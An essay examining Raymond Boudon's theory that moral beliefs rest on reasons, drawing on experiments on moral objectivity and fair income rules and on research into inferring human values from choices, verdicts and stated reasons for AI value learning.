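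Boudon must also decide how much to include in a person's position. Suppose a warrior thinks it right to kill prisoners and a pacifist thinks it wrong. If the warrior believes that freed prisoners always return to burn the village, evidence might change his mind. If he values honour above life, Boudon needs to say what reason the warrior has for that. Boudon could count the warrior's upbringing as part of his position, but then "valid for anyone in the same position" would mean little more than "valid for anyone brought up to think so". A moral relativist, who holds that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person, could accept that.

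### Do people think their moral beliefs are objective?

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested how objective people think their moral beliefs are. They gave participants statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, and told them that someone else disagreed with their answers. Participants then said whether the other person was mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was. They treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than statements of taste.

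But the answers varied a lot between moral issues. People were fairly sure that anyone who approved of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday was mistaken. They were much less likely to say that someone who disagreed with them about abortion or assisted dying was mistaken, although many had firm opinions on both. In a follow-up study in 2012, Goodwin and Darley found that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think more people share it.

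Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, asked people about moral disagreements and varied who was disagreeing. In one story, a man stabs a passer-by to test his new knife. Participants mostly agreed that if two people from their own culture judged this differently, at least one must be wrong. They were less sure when one person came from an isolated warrior tribe, and less sure still when one came from another planet and had a very different psychology. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, gave people a wider choice of philosophical positions and found that most leaned away from the view that moral truths are objective.

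These results are a problem for Boudon's fourth proposition, which requires people to see their reasons as objectively valid. A woman who opposes abortion but says that her opponents need not be mistaken seems to have a moral belief without meeting his condition. He could reply that she thinks everyone should give her reasons some weight, even if they reach a different conclusion. That is plausible, but the experiments covered conclusions but not reasons, so they do not show whether he is right. His theory fits best where people agree, as they do about robbing banks.

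### Sharing out income

If people find the same reasons strong once they set aside their own interests, they should be able to agree on a fair distribution of income. Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, which he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose to maximise the group's total or average utility.

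In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) put the question to groups of students in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland. Each group discussed several rules and tried to agree on one. In most of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each student to an income class. In others, the students earned money at a task, but chose the rule before learning what the task was.

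Of the 81 groups, 78% chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or "floor". Almost none chose Rawls's difference principle. Under comparable conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose the floor, although Poland was under communist rule and the Polish students had noticeably different attitudes to luck, risk and individual achievement.

Boudon used these experiments against Rawls because people in something like the situation Rawls described did not choose the principle he expected. The experiments are good evidence that the difference principle does not describe ordinary opinion. But the students still knew their own talents and ambitions, and one planned to be making "a hell of a lot of money" after the age of fifty. Rawls's imaginary choosers don't know these things about themselves, and they are choosing the conditions of their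 whole lives, while the students were choosing what they would take home from an experiment. So a defender of Rawls could accept the result and still think the difference principle is just.

The students' discussions are more useful for Boudon's theory because they contain reasons. Many students said that without a floor people would starve, or that poverty would lead to crime. Others worried that a high floor would discourage work. These reasons are all about consequences, but some students also appealed to what people deserve, as Boudon would expect. One said that those who study and contribute more should earn more, and that welfare "is not justice". Another answered that a civilised society should be able to carry a tenth of its members, and the first student offered to carry 2%. Better information might not have settled their disagreement, because they seem to have recognised the same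 considerations but weighted them differently.

The Polish groups also set much higher income floors than the North American groups. The average floor was about $19,700 a year in Poland and between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, just above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. So people may agree on a general principle and still disagree about how much a poor family should get.

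Agreement on the floor may not even require a shared moral reason. One student pointed out that nobody knew what skills the task would need, so they should choose a rule under which everyone left with something. A selfish but cautious person would say the same, to insure herself against leaving with nothing. Frohlich and Oppenheimer intend the method to work this way, because people who don't know their own position must consider everyone's. But it means we can't tell from the students' agreement whether they were being fair or protecting themselves.

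### Are values becoming more rational?

Demeulenaere finds three general principles in Boudon's scattered examples. The first is human dignity, which Boudon treated as needing no further justification. The second is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the idea that people judge better when their own interests are not at stake. The third is that better norms tend to appear and replace worse ones. For example, once a country has separated the powers of its courts, parliament and government, it becomes very hard to argue for merging them again.

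Boudon (2014), in *Why I became a sociologist*, compares the third principle to Darwin's theory, with new ideas as the mutations and people's good sense selecting among them. He looked for evidence in the World Values Survey, which covered 43 societies between 1990 and 1993. In the seven Western countries he compared, people gave similar answers to many moral questions, and their answers varied systematically with age and education. He concluded that each generation took a more rational view of morality, religion and authority than the one before.

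But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the young differ from the old because they belong to a different generation or because people become more traditional as they get older. Better-educated people may have thought harder about their values, or they may have picked up their teachers' opinions, which is the sort of explanation by upbringing that Boudon wanted to replace. He explained the answers by systems of reasons, but he had to supply the reasons himself. His seven countries were also rich Western democracies with much shared history, so their agreement is little evidence about the other 36 societies.

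His treatment of religion makes the theory harder to test. He reports that people in most places were becoming more sceptical about religious ideas, including God, but not about the soul. He explains the exception with Durkheim's suggestion that the soul symbolises the pull everyone feels from values that seem to come from outside oneself. This may be true, but if the theory can attribute the decline of some beliefs to growing rationality and the survival of others to their sensible symbolic meaning, it would fit any pattern in the survey.

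### The death penalty forecast

Boudon did make one prediction that figures can test. He expected the death penalty to disappear gradually, including in the United States, because it is cruel, does not deter, and makes judicial errors impossible to correct. He thought that these were objective reasons and that impartial people in Europe no longer debated the matter. (Only cruelty could be a reason apart from any further consequences.)

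Sixteen countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1977, and Amnesty International counted 113 at the end of 2024. Amnesty recorded executions in only 15 countries that year, the fewest it had ever found. Yet it recorded at least 1,518 executions, the most since 2015, not counting the thousands it believes China carried out. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Iraq accounted for about nine-tenths of the recorded executions.

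The American figures are mixed as well. By 2021, 23 states had abolished the death penalty. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 25 in 2024, then nearly doubled in 2025, mostly because of a sharp increase in Florida. In Gallup's polls, support for the death penalty fell from 80% in 1994 to 53% in 2024, with less support among younger adults. So Boudon was broadly right about the direction of American opinion, but the United States has not abolished the death penalty, and the recent rise in executions goes against his forecast.

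Boudon's forecast is hard to disprove because he gave no date and accepted Weber's view that historical events can hold up rationalisation. A defender could therefore treat the increase in Florida, and the next one, as a temporary setback. To make the forecast testable, Boudon would have had to say how long a reversal could last before it counted against him.

Even full abolition would not show that citizens' good sense caused it. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls found that most French people wanted to keep it. Later, eastern European countries had to commit to abolition to join the Council of Europe. Politicians may have acted on good reasons in both cases, but they were not following a change in public opinion. Many supporters of the death penalty are also unmoved by evidence that it does not deter crime, so one of Boudon's three reasons may have less influence than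 he supposed.

### Good reasons and reasons that seem good

Boudon needs a general test to tell a good reason from one that merely seems good to the person who has it. Demeulenaere objects that Boudon never provides such a test. In a sense everybody has good reasons for what they do, and Boudon judges each example on its own merits. The missing test matters more for moral beliefs than for factual ones, which evidence can often settle.

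Boudon thought people forgive the high incomes of sports stars because they result from the choices of millions of fans. He said people are naturally shocked by the privileges communist states gave their athletes, because officials decided on those. Jacquemain, in *La réalité morale et le sociologue*, replies that one could just as well think it fairer for a society to debate its highest incomes than to leave them to the market. One could also argue from Boudon's own principle, that rewards should match contributions, that footballers earn far more than they contribute. Both sides have reasons they could offer to anyone, and Boudon's theory does not determine which are stronger.

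Demeulenaere suggests a partial remedy. I cannot persuade you to accept a rule just by saying it is in my interest, because you need a reason that applies to you or to people generally. A landlord cannot justify higher rents to his tenants by saying he wants more money; he has to mention something like the cost of repairs. This requirement is part of justifying anything to another person, so it should apply in any culture. It excludes some bad reasons, but it would not settle the argument about footballers, where nobody appeals to his own interest.

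The history of unjust norms makes the lack of a criterion more serious. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and he presented this as a truth about human beings, not as a convenience for slave-owners. If people believe what they see strong reasons to believe, the many people who once accepted slavery saw strong reasons for it. Boudon can answer that they lacked information, or that their interests biased them. He says that people rely on good sense only where interest and passion don't get in the way.

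This answer is reasonable, but it makes it easy for sociologists to attribute the beliefs they approve of to reasons and the ones they disapprove of to bias. They would need to identify the bias without first deciding that the belief is unjust. For example, they could check whether people who gained nothing from slavery were quicker to condemn it than people of the same period and education who profited from it. If both groups found slavery equally acceptable, self-interest would be a poor explanation, and Boudon would have to look for missing information instead.

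Group pressure is a further difficulty. Demeulenaere gives the example of people who believed before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, partly because they belonged to groups where dissent was hard and members reinforced one another's certainty. Boudon also has a partial answer to this. He quotes Tocqueville's remark that we believe a million things on other people's word, and points out that it is often sensible to trust a neighbour who seems better informed.

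If a thousand people have all copied a belief from one neighbour, their agreement provides no more evidence than his belief alone. Goodwin and Darley's finding about consensus suggests that the same thing can happen with moral beliefs, since people may take a belief to be objective partly because everyone around them holds it. A person in such a group would satisfy Boudon's condition that others should share her reasons, without knowing how weak those reasons were.

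### From explaining a belief to endorsing it

A sociologist can explain why people support democracy without judging whether they are right, but Boudon usually wanted to do both. *Raymond Boudon*, a profile from GEMASS, his former research centre, says that his way of explaining values is "rooted in a normative one". It lists democracy and the abolition of slavery among the things that can be explained only by the good reasons of people with adequate information. Anyone who calls the reasons "good" in this sense is already siding with the people who hold them.

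According to Jacquemain, Boudon's case for democracy explains people's agreement by the strength of the reasons for it, and also uses that agreement as evidence that the reasons are strong. Boudon starts from the principle that governments exist to serve the governed, which he thinks is part of the idea of government. He concludes that democracy is objectively better than earlier systems, and that disputing this now is as unreasonable as disputing the conservation of energy. He adds that people would not generally agree about democracy if their opinion had no objective basis.

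Jacquemain objects that Hitler, Stalin and Khomeini all had wide popular support at some point, and asks whether Nazism would have become good if nobody had opposed it. Boudon would say no. If so, agreement alone cannot prove that a value is objective, and he needs an independent argument for each value he defends.

A dispute about working hours shows how easily a sociologist's own opinions can affect who he counts as impartial. Boudon noted that most employees and unemployed people in France favoured a shorter working week, and attributed this to self-interest. Employers tended to oppose it, and he thought they were closer to the impartial spectator because they could see how higher costs would affect their workers. But employers also have to pay those costs, so somebody with different politics could call them biased and say the workers had the wider view. To apply the idea fairly, Boudon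 would have needed to ask people with nothing to gain or lose.

Jacquemain thinks Boudon's search for people's reasons and his idea of objective values are each defensible separately. He objects to using the truth of a value to explain why people believe in it, because the sociologist must then say which values are true, and will probably choose his own.

### What relativists and realists can accept

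Moral realists hold that there can be moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes. Jacquemain reports an argument for this view from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If I dislike shrimps, I don't think you ought to dislike them too, but if I oppose torture, I think you ought to oppose it and I will try to convince you. Nagel infers that moral argument makes sense only if we suppose that some values are objective. His argument supports Boudon's description of how people argue, although people might be wrong to suppose that some values are objective.

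A realist should reject Boudon's use of general agreement as proof. She can still accept that people have reasons for their moral beliefs, and that those reasons depend on their circumstances. She can also accept that whole societies have been mistaken, since on her view agreement doesn't make a belief true. She may even doubt that we will ever discover many moral truths.

A relativist can agree that people reason about values, that they often expect others to share their reasons, and that opinions in different countries have moved closer together. He need not think that the people he studies are relativists. He denies only that the newer norms are better by any standard independent of the people who hold them. The income experiments and the World Values Survey cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure what people accept.

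Suppose every country abolished the death penalty and, a century later, brought it back with its citizens' approval. A realist could say the whole world had made a mistake, and a relativist could say its standards had changed twice. Boudon would have to say either that people had found better reasons or that something had distorted their judgement, but he left no rule for telling which.

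## What can be inferred about people's values from their verdicts alone?

A verdict is a moral judgement or choice recorded without the reasons for it. Many systems of reasons can lead to the same verdict, so the same verdicts can fit several incompatible accounts of a person's values. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Boudon faced it when he interpreted the World Values Survey, because he had only people's answers.

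Collecting more verdicts does not always help. Suppose a pollster considers two hypotheses about the woman on the platform equally likely. One is that she condemns acts that harm somebody. The other, Boudon's, is that she condemns people who take a reward without contributing. The pollster assumes that her verdicts fit the true hypothesis 90% of the time, since people misread questions and have off days.

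He describes ten ordinary thefts, and she condemns them all. Every thief harmed a victim and also took something he had not earned, so both hypotheses predicted her verdicts equally well. The verdicts count against some other ideas, such as that she doesn't care what strangers do, but these two hypotheses remain equally likely, and would remain so after a thousand more ordinary thefts.

He then describes a man who slips into a concert without a ticket. The hall is half empty, and the man would have stayed at home if he had had to pay. He harms nobody, but he takes a reward without contributing. If the woman condemns him, the pollster can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

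new odds = old odds × (probability of the verdict on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other)

For an ordinary theft, the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. For the concert, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so this verdict moves the odds from even to 9:1 in favour of Boudon's hypothesis.

Alternatively, the pollster could ask the woman why she condemns the thieves. Suppose she answers that they did nothing to earn the money. How much he learns depends on how often such answers identify the real reason:

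| What the pollster learns, starting from even odds | She condemns harm | She condemns reward without contribution |
|---|---|---|
| She condemns ten ordinary thefts | 50% | 50% |
| She condemns the man at the concert | 10% | 90% |
| She says the thieves earned nothing, and such answers are right 80% of the time | 20% | 80% |
| She says the same, but such answers are right half the time | 50% | 50% |

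One well-chosen verdict is stronger evidence here than a fairly reliable answer, which is stronger evidence than verdicts on any number of ordinary thefts. If he had both the verdict on the concert and the 80% reliable answer, the odds would be 36 to 1, assuming that errors in the two are independent. If she condemned the man at the concert for some other reason and then looked for an explanation to match, her answer would add much less.

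The calculation also compares only the hypotheses that the pollster has thought of. Many people judge an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, and concert halls would close if nobody paid. If he had started with this as a third, equally likely hypothesis, her verdict on the concert would have left the harm hypothesis at about 5% and the other two at about 47% each. He would need another case to separate those two, such as a man who eats sandwiches that a caterer is about to throw away. The man contributes nothing, but it would do no harm if everyone did the same.

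Psychologists can invent cases like these, as Carlsmith and colleagues did when they varied how hard a crime was to detect without changing how wrong it was. Such cases are less common in ordinary life because most acts that people condemn are wrong for several reasons at once.

### Which properties matter, and how

The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have made the problem precise. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain a person's choices by two things. One is the set of properties that the person considers in a given situation. The other is a ranking of combinations of those properties. In symbols, a person in situation K sees option x only as

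x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

where P(x, K) is the set of all the properties x has in that situation, and M(K) is the set of properties that the person considers there. The symbol ∩ means that only properties in both sets count. The person then chooses the option whose x_K ranks highest. A shopper might consider whether a yoghurt is low-fat and fruit-flavoured, for example, and ignore how many letters are on the label.

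Choices can refute an explanation of this kind. If two options share all the properties on the researcher's list, the explanation implies the person will treat them alike. So if the woman on the platform reliably condemned one act and accepted another that matched it in harm and contribution, she would have to be considering something else. Her choices must also be consistent, so if she has chosen one combination of properties over every other combination on offer, she must be willing to choose it again. Dietrich and List prove that conditions like these are necessary and sufficient for an explanation in terms of the listed properties to exist.

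What can be inferred from a person's verdicts depends on which properties of the acts the researcher lists as possible reasons. If the list includes properties as specific as "being the theft of that wallet on that platform", some explanation will fit any set of verdicts, but the explanation is only that the person condemned the theft because it was that theft. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which properties could plausibly matter to somebody.

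Even with a sensible list, more than one explanation may fit. Dietrich and List describe a dinner guest, William, who politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. But if the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, he takes the biggest fruit. They suggest that the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners. Their theory also allows that William always considers size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, and ranks size first when there is chocolate. Both explanations predict the same choice from every possible basket, so his choices alone can't show whether he has a lapse or follows an odd principle. A reminder about manners might change his behaviour only if he had forgotten them.

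A researcher can make some predictions without settling such questions. Dietrich and List's most cautious method predicts a choice only when a new situation offers the same combinations of listed properties as one already observed. It is accurate as long as the person's choices depend on those properties in some stable way, whatever the real reasons are. Their bolder methods also cover situations that resemble the old ones only in the properties the person supposedly cares about. These methods can make wrong predictions if the researcher has picked the wrong explanation. Verdicts on ordinary thefts are therefore a good guide to verdicts on other ordinary thefts, but a poor guide to the verdict on the man at the concert.

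### What verdicts reveal about a moral theory

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) applies the same idea to moral theories. A theory specifies which properties are morally relevant in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together, these determine which acts the theory permits. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, including Kant's and consequentialism, permit the same acts for different reasons.

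Verdicts can still rule out some kinds of theory. In an example from Amartya Sen, it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake. If there are three pieces, a guest may take the medium one, but if the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest left and he may not take it. No ranking of the pieces can produce both verdicts, so something other than the piece he ends up with must matter. Dietrich and List count a theory as consequentialist only if the properties it treats as relevant belong to the options themselves, so by their definition the cake rule is not consequentialist. In principle, verdicts alone can therefore provide some of the evidence that Boudon wanted against consequentialism, but only if both sides first agree on what counts as an outcome.

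We cannot tell from verdicts alone whether someone thinks that different things matter morally in different places. Suppose a traveller condemns eating with the left hand in one country and accepts it in another. She may think that the choice of hand is morally relevant only in the first country, or she may think that the same thing, respect for local custom, matters everywhere. Dietrich and List prove that any theory of the first sort that fits their framework has a counterpart of the second sort with identical verdicts, so no survey of her verdicts, however long, could reveal which she believes.

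### Values or mistakes?

So far the pollster has assumed that he knows how often people make mistakes. Computer scientists who try to infer values from behaviour cannot always assume this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that get a high score, called a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes what a person does and tries to infer the reward that the person seems to be pursuing.

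The first methods, from around 2000, searched for a reward that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives. Later ones allowed for random mistakes by assuming that a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value to them. If one option is worth 2 and another 1, the person picks the better one about 2.7 times as often. The same formula is common in systems that learn from people's comparisons of two answers. But many human mistakes are systematic. If a man resolves every Sunday to stop smoking and smokes every Monday, these methods would assign a higher value to smoking than to his health.

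One might hope that a program could learn the man's values and his weaknesses together, and choose the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this does not work. They divided an account of a person into a reward, which represents what he wants, and a "planner", which represents everything that turns his wants into actions, including his biases. Even if a program knew what the smoker would do in every possible situation, these accounts would all fit:

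- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him act this way regardless.
- He wants exactly what he does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always picks the worst option.

These accounts are absurd but simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. Any account that fits must already determine what the smoker does in each situation, and a few more lines of code can turn this into the claim that he wants to do exactly what he does. This account can therefore be only slightly longer than the shortest one possible. Reversing both the smoker's wants and his planner in the most sensible account produces another that is about as short, in which he wants to damage his health but is bad at doing so.

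Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen account is short.

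They concluded that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People must make such assumptions too, since they often agree about when somebody has acted against his own interests. The assumptions may be modest. For example, the pollster assumes that when the woman calls a theft wrong, she is usually trying to say what she thinks. This rules out the theory that she loves theft and always says the opposite, but it doesn't show whether she objects to the harm or to the unearned reward.

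### Adding what verdicts leave out

The result dates from a time when programs mostly learned from actions. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed to a method that starts by assuming random mistakes, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit a systematically irrational person. Researchers have since added information from other sources. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) studied choices between train journeys. Their method sorts people into groups and estimates how much weight each group gives to each value. It requires data on which journeys people prefer and on which of two journeys they think fits each value better. In Dietrich and List's terms, the researchers supply the properties, and the program learns how people weigh them.

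Language models can supply some of the missing assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the problem that two options may differ in thousands of ways, so a choice between them reveals little about which difference mattered. The study found that language models reliably suggest reasonable explanations for a choice when asked. These could include hypotheses that a pollster would otherwise have missed. But a reasonable explanation of a verdict is not always true. Boudon's explanations were usually reasonable, and critics such as Opp and Manzo still asked how he knew they were right.

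Other systems do not try to name people's reasons. *VISTA* (2026) summarises a person's values as 32 numbers, estimated from a few survey answers, and measures how uncertain each number is. It then uses them to score other answers the person might give. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component of such a summary can predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value. It recommends checking whether the component still appears when researchers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether people agree with the label researchers gave it. A number that rises whenever someone condemns theft could predict their verdicts on many other thefts and still combine two or three different reasons for condemning it.

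### When a value comes with a superficial feature

A program may also learn to reproduce an accidental feature of its examples as if people wanted it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3, an openly available language model, sometimes added "i hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. Some of its training examples contained the phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from those examples and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. Presumably nobody had wanted the phrase, but nothing in the examples showed that it wasn't part of a good answer.

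In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick up a value or a superficial feature that comes with it. They illustrate the problem with a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned to favour the specialty rather than the explanations would recommend family doctors even if they didn't explain the treatment.

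Ashkinaze and colleagues had a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. The user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the informal assistant avoided harm and the formal one promoted justice. A user who cared about avoiding harm should choose the informal assistant, and one who cared about tone should choose the formal one. The experiment covered 11 values, such as justice, tradition and keeping one's word, and 20 superficial features, in settings from healthcare to shopping.

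The nine models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, followed the value in 30% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial feature.

Like the ten ordinary thefts, the user's earlier choices fit both hypotheses equally well, so these low rates are not simply errors. That would explain why the rate was almost the same whether a model saw 5 choices (31%) or 40 (30%). The benchmark therefore measures what the models assume when the evidence is neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that a user will follow the value, and some users do care more about tone.

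Even when the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. The models could accurately match options to values when the researchers named the values, so their main difficulty seems to have been inferring the value from the choices. In a related test, people predicted the choice that fitted a user's value 91% of the time, but they had also been told the value, so this does not show how well they would infer it.

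All nine models are several generations old, and they were given the examples only in a prompt, not trained on them. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models would do, especially after training. The design will stay useful for longer, because it shows what kind of example can distinguish a value from a feature that accompanies it.

Researchers can include such examples in training. In experiments with artificial data, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs of answers that differ only in a superficial feature and labels them as equally good. This teaches a model that the feature makes no difference by itself, much as a pollster might learn from two thefts that differ only in the thief's accent. But someone has to know which features are superficial. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to find them automatically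 by assuming that a connection is accidental if the model's earlier, broader training gave no reason to expect it. This may work for stock phrases but could be risky for moral verdicts, because a small religious community may have reasons that a model trained mostly on other people's writing would not predict.

### Predicting one value from another

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about how much a machine could infer. He observes that anyone can tell he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, even though nobody has watched him run away from one there. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want one either. Both inferences are possible because scorpions threaten people's health, which nearly everyone values.

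De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected like this, as means to ends. His main example is Miriam, who wants to be vaccinated because she does not want flu. He proposes that the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is the difference that o makes to its expected value, given what the person believes. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so vaccination is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. If she thought she was immune already, it would be worth nothing.

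He complains that standard methods lose this information. From data showing that Miriam got vaccinated, a program may infer that she enjoys it. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands or avoid a coughing colleague. A program that represented her reasons for wanting the vaccine could predict both. It could also predict her attitude to disasters that have never happened, since they would destroy things she is known to value.

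The method works better for inferring means from ends than the reverse. If Miriam fears flu and trusts the vaccine, she will probably want it. But if we know only that she got vaccinated, we cannot conclude that she fears flu, because her employer may have required it. The inference also depends on the person's beliefs. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, perhaps because he likes anchovies or because he thinks it is tuna. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

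### Premises instead of means

The moral beliefs Boudon describes often rest on reasons rather than consequences. A clerk in Mills's office objects to her colleague's better desk because she reasons that equal work deserves equal rewards, not because the desk will cause something bad later.

Such beliefs can still be predicted from one another, and to that extent de Font-Reaulx's main idea holds. Someone who knew the clerk's premises could guess that she would object if her colleague also got a longer lunch break, even if nobody had suggested one. They could also guess that she would stop objecting to the desk if she learned that her colleague did twice as much work.

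His formula fits these cases less well. Consider a woman who votes out of respect for democratic principles and knows that her vote will change nothing. Because her vote has no impact on other outcomes, the formula can only represent her as valuing voting for its own sake. It leaves out the connection with her principles, just as the methods he criticises leave out the connection between the vaccine and the flu. The formula would give no reason to expect her to object when a government postpones an election.

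One could repair it by counting unfairness, or disrespect for democracy, as another outcome. But, as with consequentialising, this would only record the clerk's judgement that the desks are unfair. The machine was supposed to predict that judgement, and it would need her argument to do so.

Predictions are also easiest where people agree. Almost everybody wants to avoid scorpions, illness and catastrophe, so a machine can assume these goals with little information about the person. To predict verdicts on contested moral questions, it also needs information about how heavily each person weighs the premises. A machine told only which considerations Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students accepted could not have predicted how far apart some of them would be on welfare.

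## Does asking people for their reasons reveal their values better?

Anyone who wants to know why people approve of one thing and condemn another can ask them. Companies that train language models have mostly relied on people's choices instead. They show people several replies to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones.

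Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another, so a machine that knows only the ranking will often misjudge what someone would want in a new situation.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy where she risks severe poverty or move to a rich country without political freedom. She first evaluates each option separately for freedom and for security. She then tries to commensurate the two values (weigh them against each other), and finally decides. The second stage can fail. She may think neither country is better but also deny that they are equally good. A single score for each country cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal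 or one is higher.

This is close to Boudon's view that reasons produce moral beliefs. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some psychologists think reasons do not usually cause people's actions. They reply that reasons can still justify those actions, and that a machine could act on the justification.

Zhi-Xuan later worked with the inventors of the moral graph, one method for collecting reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a record of preferences would make the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it look like an arbitrary shift in taste. They also criticize free-text lists of values, because people often write slogans such as "Family Values". They want "thick" models of value, which would represent how a person's values support one another and what justifies them, but they say such models are still mostly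 theoretical.

### Turning written reasons into principles

Some developers train a model on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI infers the principles from people's choices between replies. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative, Grounded Constitutional AI, which also uses the reasons people wrote for their choices.

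They illustrate the need for it with a user who wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely asked what this meant. The annotator preferred the second, which was longer and named the two words it could not interpret. The annotator found the first a little snarky, because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, and thought the second more open and considerate. From the preference alone, one might have inferred that the annotator likes detailed answers.

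The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each person's reason as one or more general principles.
2. Another model represents each principle as a list of numbers, so that a program can group principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single principle.
4. A language model uses each summary to predict which replies people chose, and the principles with the best scores go into the constitution.

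A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by the number of choices it is relevant to plus nine. Adding nine lowers the score most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that correctly predicts all ten of its relevant choices scores 10/19, or 0.53, while one that correctly predicts 700 out of 1,000 scores 0.69.

The last step partly protects against rationalisation, since a reason that sounds good but does not fit people's choices will score low. But a reason that is only correlated with the real one can still score well. If annotators liked considerate replies and these tended to be longer, "give detailed answers" would predict many of their choices.

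Bell and colleagues took only half of their ten principles from the reasons people gave for their choices. The other half came from a survey that asked people what principles they thought AI should follow. People comparing ordinary replies seldom mention some important values, because most replies don't violate them. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the comments on choices and 11.5% of the survey answers.

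They then showed 51 people the resulting constitution and one inferred from choices alone:

| Question | Preferred the grounded constitution | Preferred the one from choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
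| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

This clear preference doesn't show that asking for reasons helped. The constitution based on choices alone was mostly about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The grounded one also included principles about acting impartially and avoiding harmful information. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 explanations that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. The survey answers covered those subjects much more often than the reasons for choices did. Isolating the effect of the reasons would require adding the same survey principles to both constitutions.

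Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. The clearest difference was on fairness, where the principles inferred from choices alone scored slightly higher (4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08).

Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (62.4% for the grounded model and 62.1% for the other) and on a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). But when the researchers gave the models 100 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's replies and 37% of the other's. Again, the survey principles may explain this difference.

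### Do the reasons improve predictions?

An experiment with simulated robots isolates the effect of reasons better, because the programs it compares learned from the same choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm's task is to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training examples for picking up a cube and always blue in those for placing one, so a program could learn to choose by colour instead of size.

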